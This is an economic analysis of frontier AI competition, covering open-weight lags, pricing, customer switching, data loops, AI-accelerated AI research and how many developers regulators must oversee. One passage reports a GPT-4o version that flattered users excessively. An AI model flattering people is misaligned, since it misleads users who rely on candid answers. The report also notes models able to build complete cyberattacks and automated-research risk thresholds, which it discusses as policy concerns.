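Most of these measurements count the lag from the date a closed model becomes publicly available. If a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in June, the measured lag is two months, although the leader was ahead for five.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations that defend important software. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 had a similar ability to build complete cyberattacks. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but their gap of about five months is close to Barry's estimate. A method that ignores limited releases would make the lag look shorter, because it would start counting only when Anthropic sold a comparable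 model to everyone.

The same problem affects the indexes that include only models with enough public test results. Every published figure therefore probably underestimates how far ahead the leaders are. The size of the error is unknown, because only the leaders know when they finished each model.

Followers have private models too. Moonshot must have finished K3.1 Pro before it went on sale, and it could have made a version that was stronger in cybersecurity by using data from that field. If leaders and followers both held their models back for two months, the measured lag between the companies would be about right, but the measured lag between the leaders and the public would be two months too short.

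### Who releases weights and who has stopped

Several companies that became known for open-weight models no longer release the weights of their best ones, according to Epoch AI's data on how people can obtain each model.

| Developer | Weights published | Kept closed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4, April 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | Qwen3-Max, September 2025; Qwen 3.6 Plus, spring 2026 |
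| 01.AI (China) | Yi-34B, November 2023 | Yi-Large, May 2024 |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025, and its later leading models |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B, April 2026 | The Gemini models |

Meta has moved furthest away from open weights. It released some of the best open-weight models of 2023 and 2024, but so far it has not published the weights of Muse Wonder, the successor to Muse Spark. Alibaba still publishes some models but sells access to stronger ones. A company gives up much more by publishing a model that cost billions and that customers would pay for than by publishing a second-rate one.

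American firms have moved in the other direction by releasing open-weight models, though mostly ones weaker than their best. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b two days before it launched GPT-5. By Epoch's estimates, gpt-oss-120b took about 7 percent as much training compute as GPT-5 and scored 9 points lower on the Capabilities Index, a little more than the average gap between open and closed models in 2026. Thinking Machines and Amazon have since released open-weight models too.

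Moonshot is the main exception to the pattern, because it publishes its best models even though they are close to the frontier. It may lose more by doing so as it gets closer. Licence terms determine whether other companies may sell the same model at a lower price. Moonshot released K3 under a custom licence, while Epoch classes the two versions Moonshot released in January and April 2026 as unrestricted. The phone maker Xiaomi also publishes strong models, so Chinese users of open weights don't depend entirely on Moonshot. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists one of Xiaomi's models among the rivals that K3.1 Pro overtook.

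### Prices and use

Open weights are free to download, but someone has to pay for the chips that run them. These are the developers' own list prices in autumn 2026.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |

Prices per token can mislead because models use very different numbers of tokens for the same task. In July, Artificial Analysis measured the cost per task at $0.95 for Kimi K3, $1.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. K3 was only about a tenth cheaper than Sol, OpenAI's everyday model.

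Older comparisons favour open weights much more on cost. AISI compared pairs of models on cyber tasks that both always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. AISI used advertised prices, so real costs could differ. Open-weight models are generally cheap, but the ones closest to the frontier are large and cost nearly as much to run as the leaders' mid-range products.

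Use of open-weight models is hard to measure because many copies run on private servers, where developers get no usage data. Moonshot's July pause is good evidence that demand for K3 was strong, at least for a while. Spending is easier to track, and most of it goes to closed models, partly because large models are expensive for customers to run themselves.

### Do open weights limit what leaders can charge?

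They limit prices for work that both kinds of model do well. Suppose a finished task is worth V to a customer. The leader's model succeeds with probability p₁ and costs P per attempt, and the open-weight model succeeds with probability p₀ and costs c. The customer gains p₁V − P from the first and p₀V − c from the second, so the leader's model is the better choice as long as

P < c + (p₁ − p₀)V

The right-hand side is the most the leader can charge. The Korean summary of Moonshot's announcement includes results on three tests that can stand in for the probabilities. The table assumes that an attempt with K3.1 Pro costs $1 and that a finished task is worth $100.

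| Test | K3.1 Pro | Closed model | Most the leader can charge per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (jobs on a computer's command line) | 65.7% | 66.4% | $1.70 |
| HLE-Diamond (exam questions, without tools) | 39.4% | 65.8% | $27.40 |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding whole programs) | 31.5% | 65.0% | $34.50 |

Test scores are only a rough guide to success at real work, and failures often cost money to find and fix, which would raise the leader's maximum price further. But the calculation shows how a free model can hold down prices in one part of the market and hardly affect another. For a task worth $5, the leader could charge only $2.68, even with the ProgramBench gap.

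Actual prices fit this reasonably well. GPT-6.1 Sol and K3.1 Pro cost the same per token. Moonshot charged a third less for K3.1 Pro than for K3, so it may have been responding to OpenAI as much as OpenAI was responding to it. OpenAI's best model now costs more than six times as much per input token as GPT-5 did, even though strong open-weight models kept appearing, so any ceiling they put on frontier prices is high.

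Open-weight models probably do the most harm to closed developers that trail the leaders. Customers have little reason to pay for a model that a free one beats, and K3.1 Pro passed Meta's Muse Wonder on the October index. Meta can withstand this because it has advertising income, but a start-up selling a closed model at that level would struggle. Open weights may therefore reduce the number of companies that sell closed models while increasing the number of organisations that use capable models.

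The lag is how long leading firms have to earn back the cost of a model before a free substitute arrives. At its current revenue, OpenAI would take in about $7 billion during a 64-day lag and about $30 billion during a nine-month lag, though only part of that would come from its newest models. Both sums are larger than the estimated cost of a single training run, but $7 billion would cover much less of the research behind it.

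This pressure on prices lasts only while somebody keeps publishing better weights. Moonshot could stop, as Meta has, and some American politicians want to ban open-weight models. If nobody published anything stronger than K3.1 Pro, the lag on Raschka's measure would reach a year on 1 September 2027.

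## Whether customers stay with one supplier

A free model limits what a leading firm can charge only if the firm's customers would switch to it, and in 2025 many did not. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models, open-weight models cost about 87 percent less than closed models with similar test scores. By December they still handled only about a quarter of the traffic. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), who report these figures in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, think that either the tests miss real differences or customers value open models less for reasons such as privacy and weaker support.

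A supplier's lead lasts when its customers stay even after a rival becomes better or cheaper. Switching may take too much money or work, or the product may come with software they already use. People also stay out of habit, and their use may supply data that keeps the product ahead. Customers who multihome, meaning they use several competing suppliers at once, are harder to keep because they have already done much of the work of switching.

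### What it costs to move

An application built on one model tends to fit that model's quirks. Instructions that work well with Claude may work badly with GPT, so a company that changes supplier has to rewrite and retest them. Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues (*Who will provide AI to the world?*, 2023) expected this to create the kind of lock-in that Apple has with iPhone apps. Developers stay with Apple partly because their apps work well with its payment system and other apps on the phone.

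Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on one model, and a rival offers an equally good one for 20 percent less. If switching requires $100,000 of rewriting and testing, the company recovers that cost after five months. The old supplier may well match the price or release something better before then. Frequent new models therefore discourage customers from switching for small advantages, though a large one still justifies the cost.

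In 2025 most companies had little to rebuild if they switched AI suppliers. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) found in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that only 16 percent of AI systems at large companies and 27 percent at start-ups were true agents, which plan and carry out several steps on their own. Most of the rest followed a fixed sequence around a single call to a model, and companies customised them mainly by rewording the instructions. AI can now also do much of the rewriting and testing that kept companies tied to their databases.

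Routers make switching suppliers easier still by connecting a customer to many models through one interface, and they can pick a model for each request. OpenRouter, the largest, charges a 5.5 percent fee when customers buy credits. The payments company Stripe agreed in August 2026 to buy it, according to *The AI Model Wars Are Creating a Market for Routers*, a blog post by the software company DualEntry. Economists are studying how much customers gain from routing. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates what people want in an answer, including accuracy and style, and tests sending each person or each question to the model that suits them. The method matters more than the exact gains, since current models are much better than the ones in the study.

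### Few customers switch, but shares move quickly

In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders at companies building AI applications. Over the previous year, 11 percent had changed supplier, 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23 percent had changed nothing. Changing supplier was still far more common than in cloud computing, where the CMA found that fewer than 1 percent of customers switch in a year.

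Traffic data fit the survey. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin 2025) tracked daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, while use of GPT-4o and DeepSeek hardly changed. Customers stayed with Claude even though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released a month later, was cheaper ($1.25 per million input tokens, compared with $3) and scored higher on a coding test (72.9 percent, compared with 60.4). Fradkin could not tell whether Claude was better in ways the test missed, or whether its brand and its fit with coding tools kept customers loyal.

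Customers are slow to switch suppliers even when the products are identical. Several companies may host the same open-weight model, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that cut its price by 1 percent gained only about 1.1 percent more use. Some customers probably stay for speed or reliability. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many requests, so the estimate partly reflects its routing rules.

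Despite customer loyalty, OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50 percent at the end of 2023 to 25 percent in mid-2025, by Menlo Ventures' estimate. This can happen when a market grows quickly. Business spending on access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months. A supplier that began with half of the market, kept every customer and won no new spending would have ended with 21 percent. Loyalty does little to protect the leaders while most of next year's spending is uncommitted, but it will protect them much better once growth slows.

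### How many suppliers businesses use

The most optimistic evidence on multihoming (using several suppliers at once) comes from *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025). Its survey, emailed to a Harvard research institute's mailing list in spring 2025, received 323 usable responses. Of the 281 organisations that used generative AI and answered the question, 80.4 percent used tools built on more than one model, and 38.4 percent used four or more. Technology companies were the most likely to use more than one (91.2 percent) and manufacturers the least likely (68.8 percent).

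Only 0.5 percent of the people on the mailing list responded, and people who sign up for a digital research list probably try more AI tools than most. The survey also counted any use within an organisation, so a company with 5,000 people on Copilot and one on Claude would count as multihoming. Three of the four researchers had advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases, and Farronato later joined an advisory council at Anthropic.

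Demirer and colleagues studied usage records from companies that bought models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025. But most of those companies sent over 90 percent of their use to a single model, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that they were experimenting with the others. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so the share includes companies that used two versions of GPT but leaves out those that used one GPT model on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud.

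Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, can see which AI suppliers its customers pay. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, reports in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16 percent of these customers paid both OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026, up from 8 percent a year earlier.

| Study | Who | What counts as multihoming | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asoni and colleagues | 281 organisations using generative AI | Tools built on different models, however little used | 80.4% |
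| Demirer and colleagues | Azure customers, mid-2025 | Two or more models, even from one developer | Nearly 50% |
| Kharazian | Ramp customers, early 2026 | Paying both OpenAI and Anthropic | 16% |

The 16 percent is less of an outlier than it seems, because its denominator includes businesses that buy no AI. In April, 34.4 percent of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic and 32.3 percent paid OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). If 16 percent still paid both, then about half paid at least one, and about a third of those paid both.

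Kharazian suggests that companies may keep several suppliers for good, because engineers prefer one model and the sales team another, or may be trying out a second supplier before settling on a favourite. The Azure figures fit the second explanation better. Still, a company that sends even 5 percent of its work to a second supplier has usually signed a contract, checked security and connected its software. It can shift the other 95 percent much faster than a company starting from nothing, which gives it bargaining power with its main supplier.

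### Where the 88 percent figure comes from

People often argue that the market is already closed because three providers have 88 percent of business use of AI models in the United States. Hrant Kostanyan, who works for the AI developer Reflection, cited this figure in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (September 2026) to argue for open-weight models. Reflection had signed an open letter supporting them.

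The article's 88 percent figure comes from a December 2025 Menlo Ventures report by Tully and colleagues, who estimated that Anthropic had 40 percent, OpenAI 27 and Google 21. With help from an outside research firm, Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 American decision-makers whose companies already used AI. Each reported how much of the company's AI work ran on each model. Menlo Ventures weighted the answers by the size of each company's use and checked them against published financial results. The 88 percent is therefore an estimate of spending on models that companies build into their own software. It leaves out chat subscriptions and the rest of the world, and it is now a year old.

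The same three companies had 77 percent in Menlo Ventures' July survey, but some of the 11-point rise by December may come from a change of method rather than consolidation. The July figure measured use, while the December figure approximated dollars spent, which gives more weight to expensive models.

A rival venture capital firm, a16z, ranked the developers very differently. Its *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* gives OpenAI about 56 percent of large companies' spending, twice Menlo Ventures' figure. In that survey, 78 percent of chief information officers had OpenAI's models in regular use and 44 percent had Anthropic's. Since both firms invest in AI companies but put the same three developers in front, the total for the top three is more believable than their order. The Herfindahl index is at least 2,770 using Menlo Ventures' numbers, and OpenAI's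 share alone would contribute about 3,100 using a16z's. Both figures are well above the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market.

Newer data show only whether a business pays a supplier. In August 2026, 43.8 percent of American businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic, only 0.34 percentage points more than in July, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes that Ramp's index counts a $20 subscription the same as a $2 million contract. Ramp reports that businesses are adopting cheaper models, which it considers a threat to the leading developers. In 2025, by contrast, Menlo Ventures found that customers paid for the best model and ignored cheaper ones.

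### Different leaders for different uses

One developer can dominate a single use without dominating the market. Demirer and colleagues calculated the Herfindahl index for each use on OpenRouter in 2025. Programming, health and marketing were between 3,000 and 5,000, and translation was close to 8,000, about the same as a market split 89 to 11 percent between two companies. The index for all uses together was much lower. By the end of the year Google led in just over half of the twelve uses. Anthropic led in programming until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in late August.

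The overall leader on OpenRouter changed too, with Anthropic, Google and xAI each holding first place at some point in the year. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of the market for running models, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Its customers are also developers who chose a service designed for changing models easily. In the wider market, Tully and colleagues estimate that Anthropic had 54 percent of business spending on coding models in late 2025, up from 42 percent six months earlier.

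Consumers use several assistants as well. In a survey of 237 chat users, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports these shares:

| Assistant | Used by |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.7% |
| Gemini | 47.7% |
| Claude | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek | 24.5% |
| Grok | 14.8% |
| Mistral | 12.7% |
| Llama | 11.8% |

The shares add up to about 200 percent because the average respondent used two of the seven assistants, and 82.4 percent used at least two. Only 8.6 percent of ChatGPT's users had switched to it from another assistant, compared with 31.1 percent of Claude's. Most people start with ChatGPT, so habit helps it more than it helps any rival. The respondents were more interested in technology than most people, so the general public probably uses fewer assistants.

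### Bundling

Microsoft sells its Copilot assistant with Office, and Google has built Gemini into its office programs. A customer who gets an adequate assistant this way may never compare it with others. Similar defaults helped Google keep its lead in web search for well over a decade.

Bundling has worked less well in AI so far. In coding, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot came first and had the obvious advantages, but the start-up Cursor took a significant share of the market. Tully and colleagues at Menlo Ventures say Cursor shipped better features and let programmers use new models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet as soon as they came out. They estimate that start-ups earned 63 percent of revenue from AI applications in 2025, up from 36 percent the year before. Menlo Ventures invests in start-ups, so it has a financial interest in this finding. Established companies did better with customers such as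 IT departments, which care most about reliability and links to existing systems.

Cloud companies also bundle models with their other services, but this ties customers to the cloud more than to a developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude, so a company can change models without changing its cloud contract. Google is the exception, because no other company offers Gemini. Asoni and colleagues found that 47.4 percent of organisations used more than one cloud, far fewer than used more than one model.

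### Whether user data keeps a leader ahead

Narechania's 2022 case for natural monopoly also rested on data. He argued that the first company in a market gets "more recent and more relevant training data" from its customers before any rival can. Better data improves the product, which attracts more customers, who supply more data. Google benefited from search queries in roughly this way.

Hopkins and colleagues say such a loop requires that the model learn from its users and that the improvement appear quickly enough to keep attracting people. In 2023 they thought base models met neither condition but might soon. Developers could collect ratings of answers but updated their models only every few weeks, perhaps because they feared users would manipulate a model that learned instantly.

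Goldstein and Salib reply that user data no longer matters much because models now improve mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A developer needs good problems and virtual environments for its models to practise in, and its engineers can build both without any customers. More user data can even make a model worse. Goldstein and Salib blame too much training on users' preferences for the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI found was flattering people excessively in April 2025.

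The past three years mostly support them. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, which gave OpenAI far more conversations than Anthropic could have collected, but Anthropic overtook OpenAI. xAI took first place in programming on OpenRouter without an established base of coding customers.

But agents produce more useful data than chat ratings do. When a coding agent fixes a bug, the company that owns it can see the task, each step the agent took, whether the tests passed and whether the programmer kept the change. These records closely resemble a reinforcement learning environment, which pairs a realistic problem with a check on the answer. User data and environments built for training are therefore less distinct than Goldstein and Salib suggest.

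How much this helps depends on how rare the useful examples are. Suppose one company's agents do a million tasks a day, a rival's do 10,000, and fixing a weakness takes 200 examples of it.

| How often the weakness appears | Large company collects 200 examples in | Small company collects 200 examples in |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 tasks | 29 minutes | 2 days |
| Once in 100,000 tasks | 20 days | 5.5 years |

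The larger company has almost no advantage on common problems but a decisive one on rare problems, unless the smaller company can build the examples itself. It often can once it knows that the problem exists, so the lasting benefit of having many users may be learning which environments to build. Goldstein and Salib's example of training an AI electrician implies that rivals could buy some of that knowledge from specialists who do the work. They concede that a model might learn such a trade by directing people on real jobs, but they doubt that the amount of data would be the limiting factor.

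Contracts also limit the data loop, since many businesses do not let suppliers train on their data. A data advantage is therefore most plausible for products such as Claude Code or Cursor, if enough individual programmers allow their work to be used. Anthropic's growing share of coding could come from such a loop, but it could equally come from better training methods, and market share alone is not enough to tell which.

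### Memory and integration

An assistant that remembers a customer's projects and preferences becomes more useful over time, and a new one has to learn them again. How strongly this ties the customer to the supplier depends on how the memory is stored. The customer can copy written notes to a rival in minutes. But if the supplier has trained a private version of its model on the customer's documents, the customer can take the documents but not the trained model.

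Connections to other software are probably harder to move than memory. A company might give an agent access to its email, accounts and customer records, set rules for what it may do alone, and train staff to check its work. A new supplier would have to pass the same security checks, and the company would have to learn where the new agent makes mistakes. Even if the technical connections follow a shared standard, trust built up over a year of supervised work doesn't transfer as easily.

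Asoni and colleagues saw weak data loops in 2025 but warned that they could strengthen again as applications came to depend on private data and personalisation. The evidence for easy switching also comes mostly from 2025, when few companies ran real agents. If agents do tie customers to one supplier, the share of businesses that pay both OpenAI and Anthropic should fall from 16 percent, and fewer than 11 percent should change supplier in a year.

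## Whether AI that does AI research makes a lead grow

Even if customers can leave easily, a leading firm may keep its position by using its models in its own research. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. A laboratory with better internal models than its rivals writes code and runs experiments faster, so it finishes its next model sooner. That model gives it a bigger advantage in building the one after. The gap keeps widening as long as further progress doesn't get harder too quickly. Korinek and Vipra think a model that could improve itself without human help could lead to a large monopoly.

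Their evidence in 2024 was that AI produced more than a quarter of Google's new code. The use of AI to write code has grown much since then. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The software markets of the past fifty years offer no close match for AI that speeds up AI research. Excel did not help Microsoft write the next version of Excel. Google's search queries come nearest, but they improved its results without making its engineers faster. Chip designers use computers to design better chips, but their rivals can buy the same computers. In software, a newcomer could win by building a better product when the platform changed. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a newcomer would have to build that better product with worse tools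 than the leader's.

### A simple model of a lead

A lead keeps growing only if the loop outruns copying. The following model shows where the balance tips, using invented numbers. Let L be the lead, counted in months of progress at the pace that was normal before AI helped with research. Each month L changes by

g + aL − cL

Here g is the leader's steady advantage from having more money, chips and staff, a is the speed-up it gains from each month of lead, and c is the share of the lead that copying removes each month. If a is smaller than c, the lead settles at g/(c − a). The table starts from a lead of four months, with g = 0.4 and c = 0.10.

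| a | Lead after one year | After two years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 months | 4.0 months | Stays at 4 months |
| 0.05 | 5.8 months | 6.8 months | Settles at 8 months |
| 0.10 | 8.8 months | 13.6 months | Grows by 0.4 months every month |
| 0.15 | 13.9 months | 31.8 months | Grows faster and faster |

At a = 0.10 the lead no longer has an upper limit. But after one year it is only three months longer than at a = 0.05, so it would be hard to tell early on which case applied.

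Whether a lead grows also depends on whether it is measured in time or in capability. If two identical laboratories are four months apart, and each speeds up only as its own models improve, the second follows the same path as the first and stays four months behind. But once the leader has doubled its pace, those four months contain eight months of progress at the old rate. A steady lag in time, like the few months by which open-weight models have trailed, is therefore compatible with a widening gap in what the models can do.

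### How much AI speeds up research

Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks until late October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including results for unreleased models. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the most detailed evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research at a frontier company.

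According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

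Anthropic made about 24 months of normal progress in the past year, and by the end of it AI was adding about 0.8 months of progress per month. Dividing 0.8 by 24 gives a rough estimate of a = 0.03, and METR's low and high figures give about 0.015 and 0.045. With the other numbers unchanged, a = 0.03 makes the lead settle at just under six months instead of four. This assumes a constant pace over the year. If the speed-up built up gradually, the current pace is above the year's average, a is about twice as large, and the lead settles at about a year.

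The evidence is very incomplete because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR's estimate also drops from 1.9 times to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent improvement look too big.

Anthropic's statements have been more cautious. In April it put the effect of AI "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace. In the public version of its August report, it wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's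 mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

OpenAI's figures look more dramatic. In November it published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in the nine months to November than in the previous three and a half years.

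The sevenfold figure is a poor guide to a, because the earlier period was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

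AI may also have had little to do with the change. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described the model from around the time of the change in similar terms. gw treats this as the default explanation without claiming to know that it is right. It seems at least as likely as a sudden contribution from AI. OpenAI's chief scientist does expect AI to contribute to a burst of new training methods as early as 2027, but that forecast comes from someone with a stake in the result.

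### Models that leaders keep to themselves

A follower can rent any model the leader has released and use it for its own research. Its tools then trail the leader's only by h, the time the leader holds new models back, measured in the same unit as L. The leader's extra speed is now ah, which doesn't grow with its lead, and the lead settles at (g + ah)/c.

With a = 0.10 and a delay of three months, the lead settles at seven months, whereas it would grow forever if rivals had no access to the leader's models. The lead can still grow without limit if the delay grows along with it, or if the leader refuses to sell to its rivals.

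Leading firms delay releasing some models. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that Anthropic's code output per person rose from 2.5 times its earlier level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and attributes the jump to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not announce until April. OpenAI's loss chart includes an internal model that is even further ahead than GPT-6.2.

Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration at Anthropic is hard to see in its public models alone, and that adding the latest internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Rivals therefore could not have used the models behind some of the speed-up. This does not establish whether the delay is getting longer.

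Korinek and Vipra suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leaders' best tools, which would shorten h. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a compulsory wait before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one, which would also weaken the loop.

### Experiments need scarce computing power

Testing an idea about training takes chips, so engineers who write code eight times as fast may just wait longer for results. Kwa's estimate allows for this. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, their output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. Kwa then uses a formula suggested by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

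speed-up of research = (speed-up of labour)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

Scarce compute takes away much of the gain from more productive researchers, but far from all of it. With no extra compute, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes research only 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its pace would require them to be 3.5 times as productive. Kwa prefers a figure nearer 2.5 for researchers' productivity, because AI may write longer code than people do and some of it is barely useful. That would make research 1.7 times as fast.

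AI could also learn more from each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* with eight open-ended research tasks. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for every model. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. The human baseline was the best attempt on each task from 24 recruited experts. The best human needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

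That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If the recent trend held for a whole laboratory, a model four months newer would make experiments 2.5 times as efficient and, by Greenblatt's formula, research about 50 percent faster. On the older trend, research would be only 9 percent faster. The final scores that models reach have still doubled only about every 15 months, close to the older rate. This suggests that recent models have become much quicker at finding good results but haven't improved as much at finding better ones.

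Choosing what to work on appears to be harder for AI than designing experiments for a given problem. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on papers available in 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models picked broad directions similar to the researchers' but did far worse at matching their concrete approaches. The test penalises good ideas that no human had, so it measures resemblance to human researchers more than quality.

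*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other humans and 50 percent for guessing. Safety research often lacks a clear score to aim for, so models may do better at judging ways to make AI more capable.

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details. Even if scarce compute did slow research, it would help a follower little, because the leader usually has more compute. By Greenblatt's formula, twice the research compute makes a laboratory 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast, which corresponds to g = 0.37, close to the invented value of 0.4.

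### Several leaders can speed up together

More than one company can use AI to do AI research. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, shows that pretraining loss has fallen over time at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies use different data and split text into tokens differently, so their loss levels aren't comparable and the curves can't show which company is ahead.

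Earlier accelerations in AI progress spread quickly, and an improvement that every leading developer adopts within months doesn't produce a monopoly. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability began rising faster around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step. DeepSeek matched some of the scores of OpenAI's first reasoning model about four months later.

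Two equally rich leaders can still separate when AI speeds up research for both. Between them, g is zero and the lead changes by (a − c)L. If copying is stronger than the loop, an accidental lead of one month fades away. If the loop is stronger by 0.05, the lead doubles about every 14 months.

Trailing companies with fewer chips can run fewer AI systems that do research, so they are likely to fall behind before any of the leaders do. On current evidence, a small group of leaders pulling away from everyone else is more plausible than one company pulling away from that group.

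### Ideas leak through staff and products

Ideas have leaked quickly in the past. If a leader without help from AI held a steady four-month lead, copying must have removed a share c = g/4 of that lead each month. That share is about 9 percent for a leader with twice its followers' compute, and 45 percent for one with ten times as much, where g is 1.8. Open-weight developers have stayed within a few months of the leaders with far fewer chips, so c was probably well above the invented 0.10, at least until recently.

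Rivals may be learning less from the leading developers than they used to. Korinek and Vipra write that most laboratories shared their findings on model design quite freely before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and stopped as competition grew. Anthropic said that its redactions of METR's report were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". New developers can still hire the leaders' staff, usually at a premium. But if AI does more of the research, fewer people will need to know each method, so rivals will have fewer people to hire who know it. The leaders' recent safeguards against distillation also make it harder to copy from their products.

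However, secrecy can fail suddenly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that if developers agreed to limit training but kept improving their methods, they would accumulate unused ideas that others could steal. One leak could then close a large part of the gap at once. The simple model leaves this out because it assumes that copying removes the same share of the gap every month.

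The size of the lead depends heavily on how much copying slows. With a = 0.03 and g = 0.4, the lead settles at just under six months if copying removes 10 percent of it a month, and at 20 months if copying removes 5 percent.

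## What the number of developers means for oversight

If a few leaders pull away, governments will have fewer companies to watch, but each will be richer and harder to do without. Governments will have more companies to watch if followers keep catching up, and some of those companies will publish their models' weights.

### Five developers or fifty

Overseers have to find the developers, test their models, inspect the work inside the firms, enforce the rules and respond when a released model causes harm. The comparison below assumes that each developer releases four models a year, that a testing team needs 30 days for each, and that six evaluators work inside each firm.

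| Task | Five developers | Fifty developers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding developers | Everyone knows who they are | Some stay unknown until they release a model |
| Testing models | 20 a year, work for two teams | 200 a year, work for 17 teams |
| Inspecting work inside firms | 30 evaluators | 300 evaluators |
| Enforcing rules | Few cases, against rich firms that customers depend on | Many cases, but closing one firm disrupts little |
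| Responding after release | A few firms can withdraw or repair most models in use | Slower, and impossible for published weights |

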